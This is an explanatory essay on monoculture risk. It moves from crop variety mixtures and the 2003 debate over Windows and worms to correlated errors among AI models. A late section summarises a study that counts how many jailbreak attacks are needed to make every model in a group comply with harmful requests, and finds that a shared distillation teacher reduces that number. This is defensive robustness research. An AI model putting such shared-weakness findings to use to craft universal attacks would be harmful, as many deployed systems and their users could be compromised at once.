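How quickly resistance fails also depends on how the pathogen travels. The National Research Council notes that single resistance genes usually fail quickly against wind-borne pathogens. A new race of a soil fungus that does not travel in seed may stay in one area for decades.

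### Many small losses or one large one

Diversity would still affect the size of disasters if disease never passed from one field to another. Suppose that a country divides its land equally among N varieties and that each variety fails completely in a given year with probability q. The expected share of the crop lost is q, regardless of the number of varieties. Diversity changes the variance, which measures how far the loss in a particular year tends to be from that average:

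variance of the share lost = q(1 − q) × [r + (1 − r)/N]

Here r is the correlation between the failures of any two varieties. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When r is 0, the formula reduces to q(1 − q)/N, because averaging N independent outcomes divides their variance by N. The correlated part of the risk does not average out, so the variance never falls below q(1 − q) × r, however many varieties the country adds.

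The table shows the effect for ten varieties, each with a 2% chance of failure. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The last two columns assume that, with probability r, a single cause makes all ten varieties fail or all ten survive, and that otherwise they fail independently. This is the simplest assumption that produces a correlation of r, but others with the same correlation could give different values in those columns.

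| Correlation between varieties (r) | Expected loss | Standard deviation of the loss | Equivalent number of independent varieties | Chance of some loss | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4.4% | 10 | 18% | practically none |
| 0.1 | 2% | 6.1% | 5.3 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 14.0% | 1 | 2% | 2% |

The bottom row is the same as growing one variety. The country loses nothing in 98% of years and its whole crop in the other 2%. With ten independent varieties, it loses some of its crop in 18% of years, nearly always just a tenth, and the chance of total loss is negligible.

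A correlation of 0.5 removes most of this benefit. Ten varieties then reduce the variance less than two independent varieties would, and a thousand would do hardly any better. Counting varieties can therefore be very misleading. The varieties with Yr15, for example, had a correlation close to 1 for the new race of yellow rust, although they might respond differently to another disease or to drought.

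The value of the lower variance depends on how much worse a large loss is than several small ones. If losing the whole crop is exactly ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, the rows of the table are equally good. For a country that needs the crop for food, as Ireland did in 1846, losing all of it is much more than ten times as bad. But diversity also makes failures more frequent, so someone who judges a system by how often it fails will prefer the single variety until the whole crop is lost.

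Of the three mechanisms, this one is the easiest to apply to AI agents, because it needs no contagion. The value of using several models depends on how strongly their failures are correlated, which researchers can measure.

### The rice mixtures of Yunnan

The best-known field test of mixing varieties took place in Yunnan, in south-west China, where cool, wet weather favours rice blast. Hybrid rice there had fairly good resistance, but the local sticky rice was very susceptible and lost about 32% of its yield to the disease. Farmers who grew susceptible varieties sprayed fungicide as often as three to eight times a season.

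The plant pathologist Zhu Youyong and his colleagues describe the trials in a chapter of the volume by Mew and colleagues. They began in 1997 by planting different varieties in neighbouring fields of about 0.07 hectares each, but blast was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. Blast fell sharply when farmers in another village planted one row of sticky rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, drawing on a practice that some of them had used since about 1983.

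In 1998 the team used the row pattern in all the rice fields of five townships, covering 812 hectares, and in 1999 it expanded to ten townships and 3,342 hectares. At 15 sites in each county, the researchers also planted small plots of each variety alone for comparison. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports that blast on the susceptible rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures and that its yield was 89% higher. The yield figure must already be adjusted for the number of plants, since sticky rice filled only about one row in five.

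The hybrid rice benefited less: blast on it was 1 to 25% less severe in 1998 and 59% less severe in 1999. The mixed fields produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than fields of hybrid rice alone, partly because the farmers had added rows of sticky rice without removing any hybrid rows. By the second year, the farmers no longer needed to spray the mixed fields against blast. In 2000 the planting scheme covered 42,500 hectares.

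The failed 1997 trial and the later successful one used similar varieties but arranged them differently. A field of sticky rice next to a field of hybrid rice is still a block of susceptible plants, so spores produced there mostly have susceptible plants nearby. When rows of hybrid rice separate the sticky rows, far more of the spores land on plants they cannot easily infect. The comparison fits the effect of clumping in the spread model, although the trials were in different places and nobody designed them to test that effect.

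Some of the benefit probably had other causes. The sticky varieties were taller than the hybrids, and ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development network, notes that they may have yielded more in mixtures because they caught more light. A mixed field can also have different air flow and humidity, which affect the fungus. Some of the combinations that the researchers tried did not control blast. The experiment therefore supports the specific claim that rows of a suitable resistant variety can protect a susceptible one.

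East Germany provides evidence on an even larger scale. Farmers there grew no mixtures of barley varieties in 1980, but by 1990 mixtures covered 92% of the barley area. Over the same period, the severity of powdery mildew, a fungal disease, fell from 50% to 10%. There was no comparison group, so other changes in farming or weather may have contributed.

Mundt argues that mixtures of crop varieties work better over large areas than in small experimental plots. One reason is that spores blow into a small mixed plot from the single-variety plots beside it, which reduces the difference in disease between them. Another is that spores that rise above the plants can travel a long way. An epidemic's front may then move faster the further it has gone, which gives a mixture more chance to slow it over a large area.

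### Results across many experiments

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020), the broadest review of the evidence, combined 2,004 results from 102 studies of plants, animals and bacteria. In crop experiments, mixtures of varieties had 51% less disease than single varieties when averaged over 235 experiments, and 42% less when averaged over the 55 studies that reported them. In experiments on other species, greater diversity reduced disease by about 18%.

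Crops may do better because breeders already know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose the mixture accordingly. Resistance in crops also often depends on a few genes with large effects. Most of the crop studies looked at fungi on cereals, and 29 looked at wheat, so the figure of one half is less reliable for a crop like bananas.

Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent relationship between genetic diversity and disease in wild populations, with an average correlation of −0.03. Diversity may still protect wild species. If parasites do the most harm to the most common types of host, rare types have an advantage, so heavy disease can keep a population diverse. A survey might then find the most disease in the most diverse populations even though diversity was helping them.

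A newer analysis, *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026), excludes plants and examines more closely which parasites diversity protects against. It combines 211 results from 48 studies, mostly of animals. Diversity reduced the average success of parasites, but the effect was statistically clear only for parasites that infect a single host species. The estimates for parasites with several host species also suggested protection but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. This fits the theory, since a varied population should gain little against a parasite that can infect nearly all of its members.

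Paplauskas also examined whether diversity made the amount of disease more predictable, as the variance formula implies it should when failures are not fully correlated. Diversity had no effect across all the studies combined, but among hosts that reproduce asexually, diverse populations had about half as much relative variation as uniform ones. These hosts are the closest match to a crop of clones, but the analysis compared many subgroups, so one positive result could be due to chance.

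### When mixtures fail, and why they add little yield

Mixing varieties does little good if they all share a weakness or if one race of the pathogen can attack them all. It also helps less if each variety grows in a large block, or if enough spores arrive from outside to infect most plants without any spread inside the field.

A mixture of varieties can sometimes help even when the pathogen does not distinguish between them. *Exploiting Biodiversity* and *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control* both report such cases. The latter explains that resistant plants can physically block spores, and that a failed attack by one race can trigger a plant's defences against another. Traits such as height may also matter because they change the conditions around the leaves.

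Even when a mixture halves disease, the gain in yield is usually small. Gibson and Nguyen cite earlier reviews that found an average gain of 2 to 4%. *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures*, which combines 32 studies, finds an average gain of 3.5%, rising to 6.2% where disease was severe. Under severe disease, each additional variety added about 3.2 percentage points. Plot size made no difference to the gain, which doesn't support the idea that small plots understate the benefit, though yield depends on much more than disease.

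The simplest explanation for the small gains is that disease reduces yields only slightly in most years, particularly where farmers spray. If the loss is 6%, halving it saves only 3% of the crop. Disease was cutting the yield of Yunnan's sticky rice by about a third, so reducing it could save much more.

Results also vary widely around the average from trial to trial. In *Mix and manage*, researchers grew seven wheat mixtures for three years under attack from wheat blast. Without fungicide, yields ranged from 24% below to 27% above what the same varieties produced separately, with an average gain of 2%. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* reports no gain in average yield, but the mixtures gave steadier yields than their component varieties did alone.

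The usual way of measuring the gain can also overstate the benefit of planting a mixture, because researchers compare the mixture with the average of its component varieties. A mixture can beat that average by 3% and still yield less than the best variety. A farmer who can tell in advance which variety will be best could grow only that one.

Field trials probably undervalue mixtures. A three-year trial has only about a 6% chance of including a disaster that occurs once in fifty years, so most trials miss the years when a farmer growing a single variety would lose nearly everything.

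## What happened when the comparison was applied to computer software?

In September 2003, seven computer security specialists argued that the world depended on Microsoft Windows much as a farmer might depend on a single crop, so that one attack could bring down most computers. Attacks at the time showed that machines with a shared flaw could fail together within minutes. But dividing the world's computers between two or three operating systems would have protected people less than the comparison suggested. The software industry mostly chose to keep the uniform software and randomise one feature of it instead.

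ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) describes a letter that two biologists sent to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in early 2002. The biologists likened computer viruses to pathogens and warned that an "electronic monoculture" increased the risk of contagion. The 2003 report went further and proposed that governments break up the monoculture.

### The argument against one operating system

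Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) began *CyberInsecurity* by asking which attacks could harm a whole society. An attack might disable a unique and indispensable computer, such as one that handles emergency calls, but a country has few enough of these to guard them. To harm a whole society any other way, an attack has to spread from machine to machine, which they called "cascade failure". Worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network, spread like this. Recent worms had spread fast, they wrote, because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers", nearly all of which had the same flaws. By one estimate, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002.

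Engineers usually protect a system by keeping spares. Geer and colleagues pointed out that a spare computer helps when the first one fails at random, but not when both have the same flaw and an attack can reach both. An organisation then needs a different kind of computer, just as a farmer needs more than one crop.

Much of the report concerned Microsoft's business conduct. It estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors and, on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of length, 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Nobody had counted the flaws, but the argument about monoculture does not depend on this estimate, because a shared flaw is dangerous even in well-made software. The report made a better point about patches, the updates that repair flaws. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, but many home users did not know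 how to install them, and the operators of critical systems delayed installing them for fear of breaking something.

The report's main proposal was a rule that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also recommended that Microsoft offer its Office programs on rival systems and publish the specifications that competitors needed to make compatible products.

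The report was published by a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in competition cases, although the association maintained in its introduction that the seven had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

### The worms of the early 2000s

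| Worm | Date | Computers infected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | 359,000 | Under 14 hours |
| Slammer | January 2003 | At least 75,000 | 10 minutes |
| Blaster | August 2003 | 100,000 to 8 million | No figure |
| Witty | March 2004 | About 12,000 | About 45 minutes |

Code Red infected only computers running Microsoft's web server software, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute (San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001)). Slammer infected machines running a Microsoft database program, and the number infected at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Paxson, Savage and colleagues found that it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. It destroyed no files, but its traffic clogged networks and disrupted banks, transport and government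 offices. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it exploited about six months earlier.

Estimates of how many computers the Blaster worm infected vary widely. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) puts the number at 100,000 or more, while *Blindsided* (Government Executive, 2004) gives 8 million, using figures from Microsoft and security firms. Welchia, another worm from August 2003, infected 100,000 of the 400,000 computers on the US Navy and Marine Corps network.

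No worm in the table came close to infecting most of the world's computers. The 90% figure for Slammer was a share of the vulnerable machines, meaning those that had the affected database program, lacked the patch and were reachable from the internet. The market share of Windows therefore overstated the danger from any one worm, much as a crop's overall uniformity can overstate its vulnerability.

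The Witty worm showed that a worm can spread even through rare software. Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, all running certain security products from one company, and the worm infected nearly all of them (San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004)). In the spread model for crops, a variety this rare would be safe, because almost every spore would land on a plant it could not infect. But an infected computer can make far more attempts to spread than an infected plant. At the peak, the infected computers sent more than 11 million packets of data a second, or about 900 each. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and roughly one in 360,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. At that rate, each infected computer would reach another vulnerable one every six or seven minutes.

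The same arithmetic weakens the case for using the 50% rule to stop worms. If half as many computers had been vulnerable to Slammer, each copy would have found victims half as often, and the worm would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, which is still too fast for anyone to respond in time. The rule could still have limited the damage, since an organisation with two systems might have kept half its computers working.

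### Which attacks does diversity stop?

Worms exploited software flaws, but attackers have other ways into a computer. In October 2007 the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report) ran a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack.

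| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of making the computers uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how somebody set up the computer | Helps, because experts can check one set-up thoroughly |
| Technology | A flaw in the software's design or code | Harms, because one attack works on every computer |
| Trust | The access that computers on a network give each other | Helps, because the attacker has fewer different flaws to choose from |

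The crop comparison fits trust attacks least well. Ten independent crop varieties, each with a 2% chance of failure, gave an 18% chance of losing part of the crop and almost no chance of losing all of it. If a network has ten kinds of computer with the same independent 2% risk, and an attacker who controls any one of them can use its access to take over the rest, the chance of losing everything is 18%, compared with 2% for a uniform network. Diversity reduces the chance of losing everything only if something stops a failure in one part from spreading to the others.

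In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) advised the Air Force to go ahead with the uniform desktops, add diversity automatically where it would hinder technology attacks, and reduce the trust between machines. They called a monoculture combined with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

This was expert judgement rather than measurement. The participants thought configuration attacks were the most common, but the data that could have confirmed this were probably classified. They also expected attackers to adapt once the Air Force had fixed the easy mistakes, making its uniform software a more attractive target for technology attacks. Crop pathogens adapt too, through natural selection, but a human attacker can choose a popular product in advance. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, calls the extra risk of using a common product the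 "monoculture penalty". Some of a rare product's apparent safety would therefore disappear if everyone switched to it.

### Why a second operating system might not be enough

Schneier had become more doubtful by the time he wrote *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still accepted that monoculture was dangerous but thought that computers were less alike than the 2003 argument implied. Two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, patches and antivirus programs. He noted that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

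He also thought that the 2003 argument had underestimated the cost of diversity. A firm that ran half its computers on Windows and half on Linux would need people who understood both. This would not double the cost, but a single system set up by experts could be much safer than two set up by people who knew each less well. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had similarly objected that a firm with two systems has to watch for flaws in both. Most firms have chosen uniformity, which Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* attributes mainly to cheaper maintenance, training and integration.

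Another problem was the shortage of alternatives. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using ten operating systems with no shared code would expose only about 10% of its machines to any one flaw. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable systems, and concluded that the warnings about monoculture were accurate but irrelevant. Schneier wrote that "two is little better than one", contrasting the few choices open to a computer department with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

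Splitting computers evenly between two systems that fail independently halves the variance of losses, and a hospital with half its computers working is much better off than one with none. But the benefit depends on what the surviving half can do. If a firm keeps its customer records on one system and its payments on the other, losing either could stop its business, so it has two points of failure instead of one. A column in Communications of the ACM notes that the established way to make a system more reliable is to combine diversity with redundancy. The second system has to be able to do the first one's work, just as Ireland would have needed other foods that could replace the potato.

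### Automated diversity

A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered locations in the computer's memory. Many attacks on software flaws depend on knowing these locations, which used to be the same on every machine with the same software. Address space randomisation places parts of the program at randomly chosen locations on each machine. The program still works the same for its users, but an attack that relies on one arrangement usually just crashes a program that has another.

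Suppose a worm works against only one of 256 equally likely arrangements. Each attempt then succeeds 1/256 as often. Slammer's initial doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to about 36 minutes, long enough for people to start blocking it. This would slow the worm much more than the 50% rule could have, without requiring anyone to learn a second operating system.

The closest crop equivalent is the Japanese mixture of nearly identical rice lines, but breeders had only three or four lines to mix. A computer can produce many more variants with almost no effort and choose a new one later.

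Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would build this kind of diversity into Windows Vista. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". His diagnosis had influenced the field, or at least agreed with where it was going. But Vista differed from the remedy he and his colleagues had proposed, because it made the monoculture safer without reducing Microsoft's market share.

Schneider's workshop report lists several limits of randomisation. At the time, Vista randomised the operating system but not the applications that ran on it. The protection is only probabilistic, and it fails if the attacker learns the arrangement. It also turns many takeovers into crashes, which may not help a military commander who needs the computer during a battle. It does not protect against a flaw in what the software is *designed* to do, because every variant does the same thing. The report's example is shared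 web standards, which can expose very different computers to the same attack.

### How the comparison has fared

Randomisation did not end mass infections. *Millions Hit with Windows Worm as Infection Spreads* (Prince, 2009) reported that the Conficker worm had infected millions of Windows computers, perhaps 9 million, nearly two months after Microsoft first warned about it. Windows still ran on about 73% of desktop computers in 2024, according to Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* (2024). That article revived the crop comparison after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than a pathogen, crashed 8.5 million machines.

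The 2003 report was right that shared software would keep causing large simultaneous failures. But no single attack has disabled most of the world's computers. Differences between individual machines and faster patching probably helped prevent this, but nobody can say how much, partly because the field still has no agreed way to measure monoculture. Schneider's 2008 report called for such a measure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* finds that people still rely on intuition to identify a monoculture.

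Schneier has since put more of the blame on markets. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024), Raghavan and Schneier argue that firms leave out backups because they cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. United Fruit and the maize seed companies had much the same incentive.

### What carries over to AI agents

The warning about spares applies directly to copies of a model. In the words of Gradient Institute, "redundant isn't resilient".

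The three kinds of attack also have rough equivalents among AI agents. An agent can fail because somebody gave it bad instructions or too many permissions, because its model handles some input badly, or because it accepts a message it should have rejected from another agent. A firm that standardises on one carefully tested set-up may reduce the first kind of failure while making the second more widespread. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, see a similar advantage in hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and correct if every employer uses the same algorithm. They warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture because of "a quick analogy with agriculture".

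Automated diversity is harder to apply to AI agents. Moving a program around in memory works because it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. But when a model misreads a fraudulent invoice, the weakness is in its behaviour, so every copy will tend to misread it too, wherever its weights sit in memory. To give copies different weaknesses, a developer has to make them respond differently, which may make some of them worse at their ordinary work.

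Bradner's calculation also assumes that the ten suppliers do not share code. AI developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* finds that groups of models trained on the same "teacher" model come to share more weaknesses.

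## Do copies of one model share weaknesses as clones do?

Copies of one AI model share weaknesses at least as fully as cloned plants do, because their weights are identical. Giving the copies different instructions and tools changes how they behave but doesn't remove most of those weaknesses. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, though fewer than copies do, so using a second supplier gives only partial protection.

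### Shared base models and shared cytoplasm

The closest match among crop disasters is the American maize epidemic of 1970. The hybrids had different nuclear genes, but most shared the susceptible Texas cytoplasm. AI products with different instructions, tools and fine-tuning likewise often share a base model, so a bank that buys a fraud detector from one firm and a compliance checker from another may be relying on the same base model for both.

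The comparison is weaker for heavily fine-tuned products. Texas cytoplasm passed unchanged into every converted line, but fine-tuning can change any of a model's weights, so it could remove one of the base model's weaknesses or add a new one.

Even so, closely related models can remain very similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two of Meta's Llama models, a text model and an image-reading model apparently built on a related text model. When both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. This is only one pair, and the extra training was largely about images. Training aimed at how a model answers questions might have made the two differ more.

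### What randomness and context change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs all the text so far through its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two copies that receive the same text calculate the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences, but they may still give different answers because the random picks differ.

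This randomness makes copies look more independent than they are. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misjudging one invoice and a 70% chance of misjudging another. A firm runs 11 copies on each invoice and takes a majority vote. The vote is almost never wrong on the first invoice, but it is wrong 92% of the time on the second, compared with 70% for a single copy. Voting removes occasional errors, but it also makes the model's usual answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong.

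*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in small models' rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data set. When the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). Averaging several answers from one model could therefore remove the random part of the error, but not the part the model repeated each time it answered the same question.

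The same limit applies to a team of agents that read one document and pool their conclusions. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) works it out from three quantities: σ², the variance of the error in the evidence they all share; ν², the variance of each agent's own error in reading it; and γ, the correlation between the reading errors of any two agents. However many agents join the team, the variance of their pooled answer cannot fall below

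σ² + γν²

A large enough team averages away all its reading errors if γ is 0, but ten thousand agents are hardly better than one if γ is close to 1. Agents with the same base model tend to have a γ above 0, and the paper's own test with a language model showed that this limit on averaging matters in practice. The paper also concludes that varying the agents' prompts cannot remove an error they all share.

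Prompts and other context still matter, much as weather and soil matter to a clone. In 1970, dry weather held the blight back in the western Corn Belt, although the maize there was just as susceptible. An agent may avoid a failure because its instructions include checking a payment against a register, or because it never receives the input that would trigger the failure. The weakness is still in the weights and may appear when somebody gives the same model a different job.

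Changing a model's settings often produces less variety than a developer might expect. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompts, or the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, did not fix this.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Chestnut trees were genetically varied, yet nearly all were susceptible to one fungus, so different AI models may also share weaknesses. Kim and colleagues examined this using two public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

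| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions had ten options. Every pair of models on that leaderboard, and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm, agreed more often than would be expected if they chose at random.

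Models from the same company agreed more in their errors than others did, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the most striking case on Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

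The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail. It should not be used as the correlation r in the variance formula for crop varieties, which depends on how often the models fail together. Two models whose failures are unrelated have an r of 0, but they could still choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the few cases where both fail. If they fail on exactly the same questions, r is 1, even if they choose their wrong answers at random.

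A firm that wants a backup needs a low r, so that one model works when the other fails. A firm that treats agreement between models as a sign of accuracy also needs to know how often they agree on a wrong answer. In Gradient Institute's example, a firm was falsely confident because its five fraud detectors agreed.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies on two sets of questions and provides estimates of r. The table lists its estimates beside the correlations from the study of numerical estimates. The last column shows how many independent models would reduce the variance as much as ten models with the listed correlation, according to the variance formula.

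| What is being compared | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one small model (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.73–0.91 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Answers from different small models (same study) | 0.37–0.60 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Models from one company (Chen) | 0.40–0.53 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Models from different companies (Chen) | 0.38–0.46 | 1.9–2.3 |

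The first study measured how far off each estimate was, while Chen measured only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the rows are best compared within a study. In the first study, using a different model brings a large improvement. In Chen's study, also choosing a different company adds only a little. The first study is consistent with this, since it could not show that models of the same family were more alike than other models.

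Ten models from different companies are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. This is better than ten copies of one model, but much less than a buyer with ten suppliers would expect. The gain was even smaller for numerical estimates in three of the four data sets, where averaging 14 or 15 models reduced the typical error by less than 5%. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging 15 models would have reduced it by almost 75%.

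Even r can understate the risk that all models fail at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no system that picks one of their answers, whether by voting or by sending each problem to the most suitable model, could have solved those 17. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of problems. With just 17 such failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the underestimate matters for disaster planning, because pairwise correlations describe ordinary overlap better than they describe the rare case in which every model is wrong.

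### Weaknesses inherited from a shared teacher

Different models share weaknesses partly because developers train them on each other's outputs. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model, often with its written reasoning, and trains a "student" model to produce similar text. DeepSeek, for example, used the outputs of its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. This resembles how seed companies put Texas cytoplasm into many inbred lines, although a student picks up only some of its teacher's tendencies and keeps many of its own.

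*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) measures the effect on security by counting how many different attacks someone would need to compromise every model in a group. Eight models that each have their own weakness would take eight attacks, but one is enough if it works on all of them, even if each model is fairly hard to attack. The usual tests measure how easily an attacker can make one model misbehave, or how often an attack on one model also works on another.

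The researchers first tried this on three groups of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Programs in the least varied group differed only in the random starting point of their training, while those in the most varied group also differed in design and training data. When the changes to the images were small, the attacker needed clearly more distinct attacks to fool the most varied group. The researchers then trained that group on labels from a single teacher. The number of attacks needed fell substantially, although each program alone was about as hard to fool as before.

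They then tested two groups of language models, one of six (five Qwen models and one Llama) and a more varied one of eight from five companies. They trained every model in each group on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then on reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus. At each stage they searched for the smallest set of attacks that would make all the models in a group comply with a harmful request.

| Average number of attacks needed to compromise the whole group | Six models | Eight models |
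|---|---|---|
| Before the shared training | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus's outputs | 1.73 | 3.82 |

The first teacher accounted for most of the difference in the larger group, and the second accounted for most of it in the smaller one, so neither was consistently more harmful. These are estimates, because the search may miss a smaller set of attacks.

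Some of the fall may not come from sharing a teacher. Extra training can make a model's refusals less reliable wherever the data comes from, and weaker models can be compromised with fewer attacks. In a third group, of ten small models, the measure of shared security fell by 15% while the average resistance of individual models fell by about 5%. This suggests that weaker individuals account for only part of the effect. A cleaner test would be to give each student a different teacher and the same amount of training, then check whether the group stayed harder to attack.

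### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

A simpler possible explanation for most of these results is that some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If they failed independently, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 40% chance of failing on each of the others. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but the differences in difficulty alone raise the share of questions both get wrong from 4% to 8%, and r from 0 to 0.25.

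*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applies this objection to the same leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work. The new paper estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, then tests for agreement beyond what these would produce. The options matter because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who have never met may choose the same one because it contains a common mistake. On the Helm data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

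The paper's second experiment shows why that result does not rule out monoculture. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for an AI model, so the analysis infers difficulty from which questions the models get wrong. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, these seemed to fail independently of one another, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as a hard question. When the researchers added models from other companies, some of those questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the excess agreement between those models reappeared. An analysis that includes only very similar models can therefore miss their similarity.

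A plant pathologist who studied only Texas-cytoplasm maize in 1970 would have had the same trouble, because the blight would have seemed harmful to maize in general. Worf and Arny had avoided this problem in their Wisconsin work on yellow leaf blight by planting pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm.

The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and cannot determine this from the data.

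Some of the evidence for shared weaknesses holds up. In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that did not match their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The clusters lined up better with the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* treats this as a real sign of monoculture.

Copies of a small model made estimation errors that were more alike than those of different models answering the same questions, so difficulty shared by all the models cannot explain the gap. The distillation study also held the questions fixed, testing each group before and after the shared training.

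*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) comes closest to measuring the two causes separately. It tested how well language models could read their teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and counted how often three observers of the same teammate were all wrong. Shared difficulty alone would make all three wrong 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent errors would, so it accounted for most of the overlap. Copies of one model failed together even more often than shared difficulty predicted. Mixing different models removed this excess but not the overlap due to shared difficulty.

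The dispute matters less to a firm choosing a backup than to a researcher. If both models fail on the same 8% of cases, the firm has no working model for those cases, whether the cause is a common ancestor or a hard task. The cause still affects the remedy. A different base model may help with a weakness that comes from shared weights or training, but a task too hard for every current model needs a better model or a person. A farmer has the same problem with drought, which can reduce the yield of every variety on the farm.

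### Would changing supplier help?

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms all used one model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% would get no interview. If the firms made unrelated choices, only about 0.3% would get none. When the firms used a mixture of models, about 20% got none.

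The mixture avoided most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, but a good deal remained. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so the 20% doesn't measure shared error alone. Exclusion was somewhat higher when every firm picked a recent model from a different company than when firms picked at random among all 20 models. Firms that want the best model available will tend to do the former.

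Changing supplier therefore helps most with weaknesses specific to one model, and there are probably many of these. It helps less where the new model learned from the old one's outputs, or where both learned the same mistake from similar text. A firm cannot easily tell from a product's name which case applies.

It can instead run the Wisconsin experiment by giving two agents the same instructions, tools and cases, changing only the base model, and counting the cases in which both fail. A low count is encouraging, but the test cannot reveal a weakness to something it didn't include, just as Hooker's maize trials without race T could not reveal a weakness to race T.

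### How concentrated is model use?

The more widely farmers plant a susceptible variety, the greater the danger. There are no comparable official statistics on how widely each AI model is used, and the best available figures come from companies with an interest in the market.

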